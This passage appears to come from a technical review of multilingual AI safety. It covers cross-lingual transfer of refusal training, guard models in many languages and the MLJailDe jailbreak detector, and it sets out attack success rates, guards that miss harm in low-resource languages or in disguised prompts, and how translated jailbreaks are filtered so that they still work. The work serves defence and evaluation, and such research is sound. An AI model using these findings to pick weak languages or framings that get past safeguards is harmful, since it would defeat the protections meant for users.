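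Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) found an even more favourable result for English in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on 86,000 English answer pairs, or on machine translations of the same pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese. They then compared the English-trained model with the target-language model in each of those four languages. On safety questions, the English-trained model was more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 4.5 points, with an accuracy of 82.6% to 89.3%. Outside safety, it was far behind only in ordinary chat in Chinese, by 11 to 14 points.

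Some of the English advantage may come from cleaner data, since the other reward models learned from machine translations. Hong and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on hidden states. They ran the same passage through each reward model in five languages and measured how far the five hidden states collapsed towards a single direction. English training kept the hidden states closest to those of the original model, while Korean training made them the most alike. Reward models whose hidden states were more alike tended to be less accurate, so insensitivity to language is not enough by itself to make a reward model accurate.

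*Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) also found transfer on summarisation and dialogue, where a reward model from another language sometimes worked better than one from the target language. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024), which is closer to safety, found that English DPO reduced toxic output in other languages. How well the model matched sentences in a language with their English translations predicted how well the training transferred to that language. This supports weak understanding as a cause of partial transfer, because safety training transferred best where the model already represented the two languages similarly.

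These findings are compatible with those of Shen and colleagues, who also saw training in one high-resource language reduce harm in others. Hong and colleagues tested four well-covered languages, the toxicity study covered only high- and medium-resource ones, and Dang and colleagues used a model built for all the languages they tested. None of these three studies tested Hausa or Igbo. They also measured different outcomes. Dang and colleagues measured whether answers to ordinary instructions improved, and a model can write better answers in Turkish without refusing more harmful requests in Turkish. Hong and colleagues measured whether a reward model could recognise the safer of two answers, but that preference must still be transferred to a chat model through training, and they tested that step on instruction following.

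### Changing only the language of the safety data

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested how the languages of the safety data affect how often models give harmful answers. They started with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters that complied with most harmful requests because their refusal direction had been removed. They then used DPO to teach the models to refuse again, training on pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer in up to twelve European languages. The table gives average attack success rates in the six languages they class as low-resource: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

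| Languages in the safety data | Training pairs | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 0 | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| Eleven languages, without English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All twelve languages | 34,668 | 6.0% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training only in English is not enough. This holds for the 70B model, which still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian prompts after English-only training, compared with 1.5% after training in all twelve languages. But the 8B model did better in these six languages after English-only training than after training in all twelve. Even for the 70B model, the English-only run used a twelfth as much data, so the number of examples may matter as much as their language.

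They also trained the 8B model on each language separately, with equal amounts of data. For four of the six low-resource languages, English examples lowered the attack success rate more than examples in the language itself. In Latvian, for instance, the rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. After Latvian training, the rate in English was still 35.0%. This is evidence against the idea that a model mainly needs examples in the language concerned.

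But these models had been through Meta's safety training before anyone removed their tendency to refuse. A few thousand English examples may have restored what remained of that training. In that case, the results overstate how well English-only training works on a model that has never learned to refuse. English-only training also made the 8B model much less likely to reply in the language of the prompt, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. All six low-resource languages have far more text available than Hausa or Zulu.

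The larger model's weaker transfer would be expected from mismatched generalisation, since Wei and colleagues warned that scaling up could worsen the mismatch unless safety training expanded too. However, a single pair of models is weak evidence for this.

Two other experiments deliberately left languages out of the safety data. Neuwinger and colleagues saw nearly as much improvement in the languages they left out as in the 44 they trained on, and *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) also reports transfer to a held-out language after training on all the others. Safety training evidently doesn't need examples in every language, although transfer from dozens of languages is a much easier test than transfer from English alone. The source language may not have to be English either. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), Chinese could replace English as the source for Qwen3-8B,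 which has a large share of Chinese in its pretraining data.

### Observations that would separate the causes

A better test would start from a base model with no safety training and a language it knows poorly, such as Hausa. Researchers would continue pretraining copies of the model on different amounts of Hausa text, then train each copy on the same number of safety examples, in English, Hausa or both. Native speakers would check the Hausa.

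If Hausa safety examples close the gap without extra pretraining text, the cause is a shortage of such examples. If they do little until the model is pretrained on more Hausa text, and English examples then start to work too, weak understanding is the better explanation. If mismatched generalisation is the cause, extra Hausa text followed by English-only safety training should at first produce more harmful answers. Researchers would also have to count off-target answers and refusals of harmless prompts in each run, to rule out poor comprehension and blanket refusal.

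Testing the effect of token splitting requires a separate comparison between versions of the model trained on the same Hausa text but split into larger or smaller tokens. If the version with larger tokens refuses more harmful prompts, splitting is part of the reason that safety training in English carries over only partly.

To test whether a model recognizes harmful prompts that it fails to refuse, researchers would take only the harmful Hausa prompts it answered and check whether a probe separates them from harmless ones. An intervention on the hidden states would give stronger evidence if it restored refusals to harmful Hausa prompts without changing responses to harmless ones or adding knowledge of Hausa.

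## How well do guard models work outside English?

A guard model doesn't have to refuse requests, only recognise harm, so it could protect a chat model whose refusals fail in Hausa if it can recognise harm in that language. Several recent guards have F1 scores within a few points of their English results in many other languages. But one of them, with an average F1 of 86.1%, flagged about two-thirds of the harmless prompts in Indic and Southeast Asian languages.

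### How a classifier learns wording instead of intent

If nearly every English training prompt that mentions malware is harmful, a classifier can learn to react to the word instead of the user's purpose. It will wrongly flag hard negatives, such as an office manager's question about removing malware. It may also miss a request for help writing malware when the request is in a language whose word for malware it has rarely seen.

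Translating training data unevenly can teach a guard model to judge text by its script instead of its content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes an early design in which the developers translated only the harmful half of their training data. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

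Guards trained only on English can lose much of their recall in other languages. *MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) tested two such guards on MultiJail in two groups of languages. WildGuard's F1 was 74.8% in the group with English and 50.8% in the group without it. The other guard, trained on the public English safety dataset Aegis 2.0, scored 53.0% and 19.1%.

All of MultiJail's prompts are harmful, so a guard can't raise a false alarm on them and its precision is always 100%. Recall then follows directly from F1:

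$$R = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

An F1 of 19.1% therefore means the Aegis guard caught only about 11% of the harmful prompts in the second group, while WildGuard caught about 34%. A weakness of such tests is that a guard that flagged every prompt would score 100%.

### Translating the training data

The most direct remedy is to translate the training data into many languages. PolyGuard, an open guard model, was trained on 1.9 million examples in 17 languages. HaloGuard's developers covered 46 languages besides English, and they tried to remove the keyword shortcut before translating the data.

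They began with a written policy, which they call a constitution, following a method Anthropic had used for its own classifiers. The policy has 29 files on harmful topics and 17 on harmless ones, divided into 2,940 narrow subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, a language model wrote harmful prompts and matching harmless ones that kept the topic and much of the vocabulary but changed the purpose. The arson entry, for example, lists "accelerant" as a word that fire investigators also use. Because it appears in both harmful and harmless prompts, the word alone no longer predicts the label. Contrastive training builds a similar comparison into the training objective.

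The developers then translated both halves of each pair, so that every language and script appeared with both labels. They used the resulting set of about 1.26 million prompts to train guard models with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

Translation also introduced errors. The translation models refused 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts, depending on the language, and one Swahili refusal entered the data labelled as a harmless prompt. The developers added a filter that compares each translation with a bank of known refusals, and had a second model check that each harmful prompt had kept its intent. In an Amharic trial, this checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate, so the developers turned it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, the languages most likely to have bad translations.

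### Training on a few well-chosen languages

Translating everything is expensive, and for many languages the translations are poor. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, trained a guard on 13 languages and relied on transfer to reach 87 others. They started from XLM-R, a model that turns text into vectors and whose developers had pretrained it on 100 languages. Their method has five steps:

1. Translate MultiJail's prompts into all 100 languages.
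2. Run each translation through XLM-R and average the hidden states of its tokens, which gives one vector per prompt.
3. Average those vectors over all the prompts in a language, which gives one point per language.
4. Group the 100 points into eight clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and keeps adjusting the centres.
5. Pick one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster, translate the 30,000 training examples of Aegis 2.0 into them, and train XLM-R to label prompts safe or unsafe.

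The clusters reflect how XLM-R represents the languages, which can depend on shared script and vocabulary as well as ancestry. Bansal and Mishra say they chose eight clusters because that gave "maximal inertia". Inertia is the total squared distance between points and their cluster centres. It shrinks as clusters are added, so maximising it would leave a single cluster. They may have meant the number beyond which extra clusters reduce inertia only slightly.

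CREST's 13 training languages are English, Spanish, German, Russian, Czech, Finnish, Hindi, Tamil, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Swahili and Filipino. Bansal and Mishra call all of them high-resource, but Swahili is low-resource by the thresholds of Aziz and colleagues. CREST's results therefore don't show that a guard can work without any training data from low-resource languages.

The table gives F1 scores for the larger of the two CREST models, which has 560 million parameters. English is the only language in the table in which it was trained on safety examples. The middle column gives the average over six tests, and the last column gives the score on one of them, JBB-Behaviors.

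| Language | Average F1, six tests | F1 on JBB-Behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| English (in training) | 86.3% | 78.1% |
| Javanese | 86.3% | 74.9% |
| Slovenian | 86.3% | 74.4% |
| Galician | 86.1% | 77.9% |
| Marathi | 85.6% | 73.4% |
| Georgian | 85.0% | 74.2% |
| Thai | 84.7% | 68.6% |
| Sinhala | 84.0% | 72.7% |
| Afrikaans | 84.0% | 75.0% |
| Hausa | 83.9% | 71.5% |
| Pashto | 83.6% | 73.7% |
| Icelandic | 82.6% | 74.4% |

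The average score across the eleven new languages is 84.7%, less than two points below English. But several of the six tests, including HarmBench and StrongREJECT, consist of harmful requests, so false alarms barely affect the average. JBB-Behaviors is more demanding because its published version pairs 100 harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones on similar themes. The average gap from English on this test is over four points. A model that flagged every prompt in a balanced test like this would score 66.7%. CREST scores only two points higher than that in Thai, and the smaller CREST model scored below 66.7% in Thai and Hausa.

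Other experiments support transfer within a cluster. A version that Bansal and Mishra trained only on Hindi scored 86.1% in Sindhi, while a version trained on Sindhi scored 85.6%. In Assamese, the Hindi version scored less than a point below one trained on Assamese. The choice of source language matters, though, because the Sindhi version scored only 78.0% across the whole Indic cluster, compared with 85.6% for the Hindi version.

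It is less clear that the clusters are a good way to choose training languages. On Indic languages, training on Hindi beat training on Chinese by 3.6 points, but on East and Southeast Asian languages, Chinese beat Hindi by only 0.8 points. Training on both did best in both groups. The main experiments don't compare the 13 chosen languages with 13 picked at random, so the clustering may add little beyond the benefit of training on a varied set.

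### Reasoning before the verdict

MrGuard also learned from only a few languages, but it writes an explanation before it labels a prompt. Yang and colleagues started from the 30,000 English examples of Aegis 2.0 and had GPT-4o-mini explain each label. They then translated a small subset into Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, about 6,000 examples in all. GPT-4o-mini gave each translation a new label, and the researchers dropped any translation whose new label differed from the original. In the first stage of training, Llama-3.1-8B learned to imitate the explanations and labels.

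The second stage used a curriculum, meaning a fixed order from easy to hard. For each translated prompt, GPT-4o-mini wrote two variants with local slang, places, foods or institutions. Yang and colleagues ranked all the versions by back-translation, using the similarity $s$ to the original English prompt:

$$\text{difficulty} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s > 0.85 \\ 1 & \text{if } 0.7 < s \le 0.85 \\ 2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

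Training began with level 0 and added one level in each of the next two passes. The guard learned by reinforcement, producing several answers to each prompt and shifting towards those that earned more reward than the others. The reward had four parts:

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{format}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{correct}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{language}}$$

The first part is 1 if the answer has the required form and −1 if it doesn't, and the second is 1 if the verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong. For the third, a small separate classifier judges the prompt from the guard's explanation, and its confidence score is added if the verdict is right and subtracted if it is wrong. The last part rewards explanations in the prompt's language, with 0.5 at level 1 and 1 at level 2.

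Yang and colleagues intended a low similarity score to indicate that a variant is full of local references, but it can also mean that the translation model badly mistranslated an ordinary sentence. In languages that the model translates poorly, the curriculum may partly sort prompts by translation errors.

On MultiJail, MrGuard's F1 was 97.4% in languages it was trained on and 96.2% in three others. The second figure implies a recall of about 93%, compared with 11% for the Aegis guard, which was trained on the same English data. MrGuard adds translated data, explanations and reinforcement learning, so this comparison can't show which of them helped. GuardReasoner, an English-trained guard that also writes explanations, reached about 64% on the same three languages. Explanations may account for part of the gain, although GuardReasoner also had about four times as much English data.

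The MrGuard abstract claims a lead of more than 15% over recent guards. Across five benchmarks, MrGuard beat GuardReasoner, the strongest of those guards, by an average of about 10 F1 points in MrGuard's training languages and 15 in new ones. Because the main results are all F1 scores, they don't show how often MrGuard flags harmless prompts.

### Translating the prompt first

The remaining remedy is to keep the guard in English and translate each prompt before classifying it. *X-Guard* (2025) describes a working system that does this after detecting the prompt's language. Its developers tested it on more than 65,000 examples in 132 languages.

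*Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023), a study of moderation on Reddit, compared three approaches. Translating posts into English at test time usually gave the best results. Translating the English training data into each language did worse in most cases, possibly because translation errors do more harm when the classifier can learn them during training. A single multilingual model came close to the best result in most cases, and the researchers thought it might suit real moderation better because there is no translation model to maintain.

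*Translate, then Detect* (2025) tests toxicity detection in 16 languages. In 13 of them, translating the text first worked better than using classifiers that had not been trained on data like the test data. The benefit was larger for languages with more resources and better machine translation. Translation is therefore a good choice when the target language has a good translator but no suitable labelled data. Languages like Hausa or Igbo may have neither. The study doesn't show that translation beats a classifier with good training data in the target language.

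Performance also depends on the detector used after translation. Conventional classifiers did better overall than language models asked to act as judges, and for low-resource languages they did better in six of seven comparisons on translated text.

Bansal and Mishra's results include a small, unintended test of whether to translate prompts before screening them. On IndicSafe, the larger CREST model scored an F1 of 81.8% on the original prompts and 84.9% on English translations of them. PolyGuard-Qwen, a larger guard, scored 91.4% on the translations. On this evidence, a good translation followed by a strong guard was nearly ten points better than a small multilingual guard working on the original prompts. How far this result generalizes depends on the quality of the translator.

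Translating prompts before the guard checks them has two other weaknesses. A language detector has no single right answer for a prompt that mixes languages. If a language model does the translating, it may refuse to translate a harmful prompt or soften it, as HaloGuard's developers found. The guard then receives a milder text than the chat model does.

### Recall and false positives on PolyGuardPrompts

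PolyGuardPrompts, the test set released with PolyGuard, has about 29,000 prompts with answers in 17 languages, built largely by machine-translating an English dataset and having people check the result. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores on these prompts of 89% for PolyGuard-Qwen, 85% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, 80% for NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, 73% for Meta's Llama Guard 3, and 66% for the newer Llama Guard 4. PolyGuard has an advantage here because the same project produced both its training data and the test set.

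These scores combine all 17 languages and don't separate missed harm from false alarms. HaloGuard 1.0 reports the two errors separately for each language group, but only for its own two models. In the table, recall is 100% minus the published miss rate.

| Language group | 0.8B: recall | 0.8B: false positive rate | 0.8B: F1 | 4B: recall | 4B: false positive rate | 4B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
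| English | 99.7% | 22.1% | 87.1% | 99.7% | 16.1% | 90.3% |
| European and Hebrew | 99.0% | 16.2% | 89.8% | 98.7% | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 98.6% | 22.5% | 86.4% | 98.1% | 17.6% | 88.6% |
| Arabic-script | 98.0% | 22.9% | 85.9% | 97.4% | 17.8% | 88.2% |
| Indic | 94.2% | 68.5% | 66.2% | 90.7% | 60.7% | 67.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 91.3% | 62.7% | 66.6% | 88.0% | 52.6% | 68.4% |

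This test is probably PolyGuardPrompts itself, although the report describes it as a separate internal test and presents the matching average F1 as reassuring. The averages match for both models, at 86.1% and 88.0%. Weighting each language group by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts also reproduces the published averages for F1, misses and false positives to within rounding. If the tests are the same, the Indic row covers only Hindi and the Southeast Asian row only Thai, because PolyGuardPrompts has one language from each of these groups. It has no African languages.

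*HaloGuard 1.0* also compares these false positive rates with an English rate of 4.3%, which comes from a different set of benchmarks. Compared with the English rate in the same table, the rate is lower for the European group, about the same for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic-script languages, and roughly three times as high for Indic and Southeast Asian languages.

An F1 of 66% understates this failure. The table's figures imply that about 43% of the prompts are harmful, so a guard that flagged every prompt would score 60%. The developers attribute the failure to thin coverage, because these two groups had among the smallest shares of harmful examples and lost many to translation refusals. That explanation doesn't fully fit their data, since the European group did best with an even smaller share of harmful examples (26.7%, compared with 28.7% for Indic languages).

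HaloGuard's developers used 49,550 prompts from WildGuard's training data as style examples for their own data. PolyGuardPrompts comes from the same WildGuard collection, so HaloGuard had learned from text imitating the same kind of prompts, though it had not seen the test prompts themselves. The developers still call PolyGuardPrompts a true test on unfamiliar data because their own data shares no English source with it.

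### Rules that differ from country to country

Most guards use one list of harms for the whole world. Zhao, Chen and colleagues built BabelSafe to test whether guards can apply local rules instead. They collected 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI, and had GPT-5 extract specific rules from each in its original language. Language models then wrote prompts that broke or respected each rule, without translation. BabelSafe has 13 language settings, with separate ones for French in France and French in Canada because the two countries have different rules.

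Direct prompts break a rule fairly openly, and each has a minimally changed harmless counterpart. Disguised prompts present the violation as routine professional business, using local institutions and phrasing. Their harmless counterparts mention the same forbidden practices for a legitimate purpose. The table pools results from all the languages.

| Guard | Direct: recall | Direct: false positive rate | Disguised: recall | Disguised: false positive rate |
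|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 30% | 4% | 16% | 1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| Nemotron 8B | 59% | 16% | 14% | 0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 22% | 21% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, given the rule | 94% | 27% | 72% | 0% |
| BabelGuard-7B, given the rule | 99% | 6% | 97% | 19% |
| BabelGuard-7B, given a rule absent from its training | 77% | 9% | 72% | 4% |

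The guards' low recall, including Qwen3Guard's 4%, shows that their categories don't cover these laws. Many of the rules concern how companies build and sell AI systems, such as requirements for human oversight or for labelling generated content. A guard trained to catch requests about weapons or self-harm has no category for a company that wants to skip an audit. Recall would probably be low in English too, so the 4% isn't evidence that Qwen3Guard fails to understand Korean or Turkish.

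Zhao, Chen and colleagues built BabelGuard themselves and trained it on other prompts written for the same rules as the test prompts. The last row is a fairer measure of its ability because it shows an earlier version tested on rules that the researchers had held back from training. That version's F1 was 83% on direct prompts and 82% on disguised ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies whatever policy it is given, scored 85% and 84% on the whole test without any training on BabelSafe. BabelGuard's remaining advantage is speed, since it takes about 1.5 seconds per prompt compared with 13 for gpt-oss-safeguard.

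The only results by language are BabelGuard's F1 scores. On disguised prompts, these range from 88% in French to 93% in Portuguese, with English at 92%, so there is no sign of a gap between English and the other languages. But all 13 settings use well-resourced languages, and BabelGuard was trained on all of them.

### Translated tests and wrong labels

Test sets written by native speakers are scarce, so developers often translate English ones. *AprielGuard* (2025) cites this scarcity as its reason for machine-translating its English benchmarks. CREST's training data and main non-English tests are also machine-translated. A guard can do well on such tests if it handles machine-translated text, which may be more regular than what people write. Translated tests also favour systems that first translate prompts into English, because this may restore something close to the original wording.

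CREST's larger model scored 56.8% on Cultural Kaleidoscope, which covers harms specific to particular cultures, far below its 84.7% average on translated tests in new languages. The smaller model scored 69.4%, and Llama Guard only 26.9%. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge the weakness and link it to their reliance on machine translation. Oppong and colleagues test for the same problem inside chat models, using culturally rewritten prompts in African languages.

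Scores from different studies are also hard to compare, even for the same guard and benchmark. On XSafety, a multilingual test of 14 safety issues, Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of about 62% in Yang and colleagues' results and 23% in those of Zhao, Chen and colleagues. Yang and colleagues cover only some of the benchmark's languages, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 40 points. The two studies may also have treated the labels differently.

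BabelSafe's labels can be wrong. Five language models labelled the data, and Zhao, Chen and colleagues kept only the prompts and answers on which at least four agreed. When people were shown samples with the relevant rule, their individual judgements matched the labels 88.1% of the time for direct prompts, 82.8% for disguised prompts and 72.6% for model answers. BabelGuard catches 97% of the disguised violations, so it may agree with the labels more often than people do. It may have learned some of the labelling models' tendencies along with the rules.

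HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their guard had disagreed with the labels in a set of English benchmarks, judging each case against their own policy. They judged the benchmark wrong in 51.5% of the cases and their guard wrong in 45.6%, and found 2.9% unclear.

They judged the benchmark's label wrong in 77% of the cases where HaloGuard had passed a prompt labeled harmful. One such prompt was "Tell me a joke about men". They judged the label wrong in only 3% of the cases where HaloGuard had flagged a prompt labeled safe. After the label corrections, the smaller model's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1% and its F1 rose from 90.9% to 95.3%.

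The developers' examples are convincing, and some of the labels are surely wrong. But they were auditing a benchmark on which they score their own model, HaloGuard, using the same policy that generated its training data. If that policy is too lenient on some topic, HaloGuard will have learned to be too lenient there, and the audit will count its answers as correct. The developers also examined only the cases where HaloGuard and the benchmark disagreed. When both make the same mistake, HaloGuard's answer still counts as correct, so the corrections could only raise its score. The developers call the corrected figures conservative because they did not review every disagreement, but that doesn't remove this bias. They also didn't rescore the competing guards, some of which may have lost points because of the same wrong labels.

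A fairer audit would have outside reviewers label a random sample of prompts without seeing any guard's decisions, then rescore every guard against those labels. It would also have to cover languages other than English, because a translated benchmark normally keeps the English labels. If the English original wrongly labels a joke as harmful, PolyGuardPrompts can repeat the error in 17 languages, and a guard that correctly allows the joke would be marked wrong in each.

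## Can a detector be trained to ignore the language of a prompt?

Training a guard model on the same requests translated into many languages doesn't ensure that it ignores language, because ordinary training only rewards correct labels. The model can learn separate cues for each language, and those cues may be useless in a language that wasn't in its training data. MLJailDe, the detector that Jiang and colleagues published in June 2026, adds a training objective meant to prevent this. It pulls jailbreaks in different languages towards one another in the detector's internal representation and pushes them away from harmless prompts.

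In its best run, MLJailDe reached an F1 of 98.5% across eleven languages, and it did nearly as well in languages excluded from its training. Most of the improvement comes from the translated training data. The test can't show whether MLJailDe detects a user's intent or just the way people wrote jailbreaks in 2023.

### Choosing translations that still work

Jiang and colleagues drew 300 jailbreaks and 300 harmless prompts, all in English, at random from JailbreaksOverTime. They set aside 30 of each for testing and translated the other 540 into Bengali, Tamil, Urdu, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu, Gujarati, Burmese, Javanese and Swahili. For each prompt and each language, their method has five steps:

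1. A language model writes three different translations of the prompt.
2. It translates each of them back into English.
3. A model scores how accurately each back-translation matches the original, from 1 to 5. Translations that score below 4 drop out.
4. The survivors have to pass a test of function, again with a threshold of 4. For a harmless prompt, a model answers both the original and the back-translation, and the two answers must agree in meaning. For a jailbreak, a model answers the translated prompt, and the answer must be harmful.
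5. The translation with the highest score joins the training data. If none of the three passes, the prompt has no example in that language.

The test of function is included because a translated jailbreak can keep its meaning but fail as an attack. For example, GPT-3.5 gave fewer unsafe answers when Deng and colleagues translated their English role-play prompt.

The finished training set has 2,232 harmless prompts and 1,239 jailbreaks, including 270 English originals in each group. Filtering left an acceptable translation for 73% of the harmless prompt-language pairs but only 36% of the jailbreak pairs. The training jailbreaks are therefore a selected group, since every translated one had worked against the model that Jiang and colleagues used for checking.

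They didn't select the test jailbreaks this way. They translated the 60 test prompts with Google Translate and checked the results by hand, which gave 660 test items. Some of the translated jailbreaks may no longer work on any model, but flagging them still counts as a correct detection.

### The contrastive loss

MLJailDe is built on DeBERTa, an encoder, which is a model that turns text into vectors instead of writing answers. Jiang and colleagues used the base version, whose developers pretrained it mainly on English. A special token at the start of each prompt has a final hidden state $h$ of 768 numbers, and this vector represents the whole prompt. Two small neural-network layers then reduce it to 128 numbers, and a last step scales the result to length 1:

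$$\tilde z = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2, \qquad z = \frac{\tilde z}{\lVert \tilde z \rVert}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Because every $z$ has length 1, multiplying two of them number by number and adding the products gives their cosine similarity. This similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

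The training objective comes from image recognition. Earlier contrastive methods worked without labels. They altered a photo in two ways, for instance by cropping it differently, and trained the model to give both versions similar vectors while pushing the vectors of all other photos away. This pushed apart even photos of two different dogs. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) used labels so that all dog photos would get similar vectors. Jiang and colleagues apply the same loss with two classes, jailbreak and harmless.

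The loss compares each prompt, called the anchor, with the rest of its training batch. Write $P(i)$ for the other prompts with the same label as anchor $i$, known as its positives, and $A(i)$ for all the other prompts in the batch. The anchor's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i^{\top} z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(z_i^{\top} z_a/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is 0.1, which multiplies every similarity by ten before the exponential. Small differences in similarity therefore have a large effect on the loss.

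Take an invented batch with an English jailbreak as the anchor, a Swahili jailbreak as its only positive, and two harmless prompts:

| Compared with the English jailbreak | Similarity before | Exponential before | Similarity after | Exponential after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili jailbreak | 0.5 | 148.4 | 0.9 | 8,103.1 |
| First harmless prompt | 0.4 | 54.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Second harmless prompt | 0.2 | 7.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

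Before training, the Swahili jailbreak accounts for 148.4 of the 210.4 total, or 70.5%. The loss is the negative logarithm of that share, about 0.35. After training, the share is 99.96% and the loss is about 0.0004. Most of the remainder before training comes from the first harmless prompt, which is almost as close to the anchor as the Swahili jailbreak. Khosla and colleagues show that the loss automatically gives such cases more weight. Here it pushes the first harmless prompt away about seven times as hard as the second.

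The formula has no term for language. It draws the Swahili and English prompts together only because both have the label "jailbreak". A jailbreak's language should stop affecting its representation because its positives come in eleven languages, and the representation can be close to all of them only if it ignores the differences between those languages.

Contrastive training requires enough prompts in each batch. Jiang and colleagues use batches of 64. At the proportions in their data, each jailbreak is pulled toward about 22 other jailbreaks and pushed away from about 41 harmless prompts. With a batch size of 1, there are no pairs to compare, and the detector's F1 was zero.

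### Class weights and the combined loss

MLJailDe decides whether to block a prompt using a classifier of the same form as a linear probe. The classifier's input is the 768-number vector $h$, so the 128-number vector is used only during training. Khosla and colleagues also discard their projection after contrastive training. They finish that training before fitting a classifier, whereas Jiang and colleagues do both at the same time.

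The training data has 1.8 harmless prompts for every jailbreak, which could bias the classifier towards passing prompts. Jiang and colleagues therefore give errors on the rarer class a larger weight. If $\pi_k$ is the share of the training data in class $k$, its weight is

$$w_k = \frac{1/\pi_k}{1/\pi_{\text{harmless}} + 1/\pi_{\text{jailbreak}}}$$

Jailbreaks make up 1,239 of the 3,471 prompts, or 36%. With only two classes, the formula weights each class by the other's share, so jailbreaks get a weight of 0.64 and harmless prompts 0.36. Each class then has the same total weight, about 797.

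Jiang and colleagues say this objective puts more weight on languages with few jailbreak examples, which should help low-resource languages. But the formula has no term for language, so a Burmese jailbreak gets the same weight as an English one. English has 270 prompts of each kind, and after weighting, the jailbreaks count for 174 and the harmless prompts for 96. In the ten other languages together, the jailbreaks count for 623 and the harmless prompts for 700. The weights therefore bias the classifier toward flagging English prompts and, slightly, toward passing the rest, even though it is meant to reduce missed attacks in other languages. Separate weights for each combination of class and language would avoid this.

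The full training objective mixes the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = 0.55\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + 0.45\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}}$$

MLJailDe flagged every prompt when the contrastive weight was 1 instead of 0.55. At that extreme, the classifier gets no training.

### How much each part contributes

MLJailDe's best run missed nine of the 330 jailbreaks in the test set and raised one false alarm on the 330 harmless items (99.7% precision, 97.3% recall). GPT-5, which Jiang and colleagues asked to call each prompt safe or unsafe, missed one jailbreak but raised 30 false alarms (91.6% precision, 99.7% recall, 95.5% F1). An operator who cares more about missed attacks than false alarms might prefer GPT-5, despite its lower F1.

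MLJailDe was much faster than GPT-5. It processed 38 prompts a second on two graphics processors, while GPT-5 took about 14 seconds per prompt.

The next table gives the results for versions of the detector with parts removed. The error counts are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Version | Jailbreaks missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLJailDe, best run | 9 | 1 | 98.5% |
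| Without class weights | 13 | 5 | 97.2% |
| Ordinary DeBERTa classifier, filtered translations | 10 | 11 | 96.8% |
| MLJailDe, plain translations without filtering | 5 | 17 | 96.7% |
| Without the contrastive loss | 17 | 21 | 94.3% |
| Ordinary DeBERTa classifier, English only | 174 | 5 | 63.5% |
| MLJailDe, English only | 295 | 1 | 19.1% |

Translated data makes by far the biggest difference. Without it, MLJailDe caught 35 of the 330 jailbreaks, and 30 of the 330 are in English. The ordinary classifier gained 33 points from the same data. Jiang and colleagues saw similar gains when they fine-tuned larger models. Llama-3.1-8B went from 53.7% to 94.0% and Qwen3-14B from 48.1% to 95.2%, but Qwen2.5-14B got slightly worse.

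The last two rows weaken the claim that the contrastive loss produces language-insensitive representations. The English training data is evenly split between the classes, so the class weights are equal and the contrastive loss is the main difference between these two versions. The loss made transfer from English much worse, possibly because it packed the English jailbreaks into a tight cluster and left their translations outside. It reduces the influence of language only when the training data contains many languages.

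With translated data, it is hard to tell how much the contrastive loss helps. Jiang and colleagues trained the full system five times and got F1 scores of 98.5%, 96.9%, 96.6%, 97.1% and 97.4%. The headline figure is the best of these and is 3 points above GPT-5, but the mean is 97.3%, which is 1.8 points above GPT-5. Without the contrastive loss, the system scored 94.3%, 3 points below the mean. But the ordinary classifier, which has neither the contrastive loss nor the class weights, scored 96.8% on the same data, only half a point below the mean.

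The evidence for the other two parts is weaker still. The version without class weights and the one with unfiltered translations both scored within the range of the five full runs. Filtering may still be worthwhile if it prevents false alarms. The unfiltered version had 17, and the best full run had 1. But the other four full runs had more false alarms than the best one, with precision of 97.0% to 98.4%.

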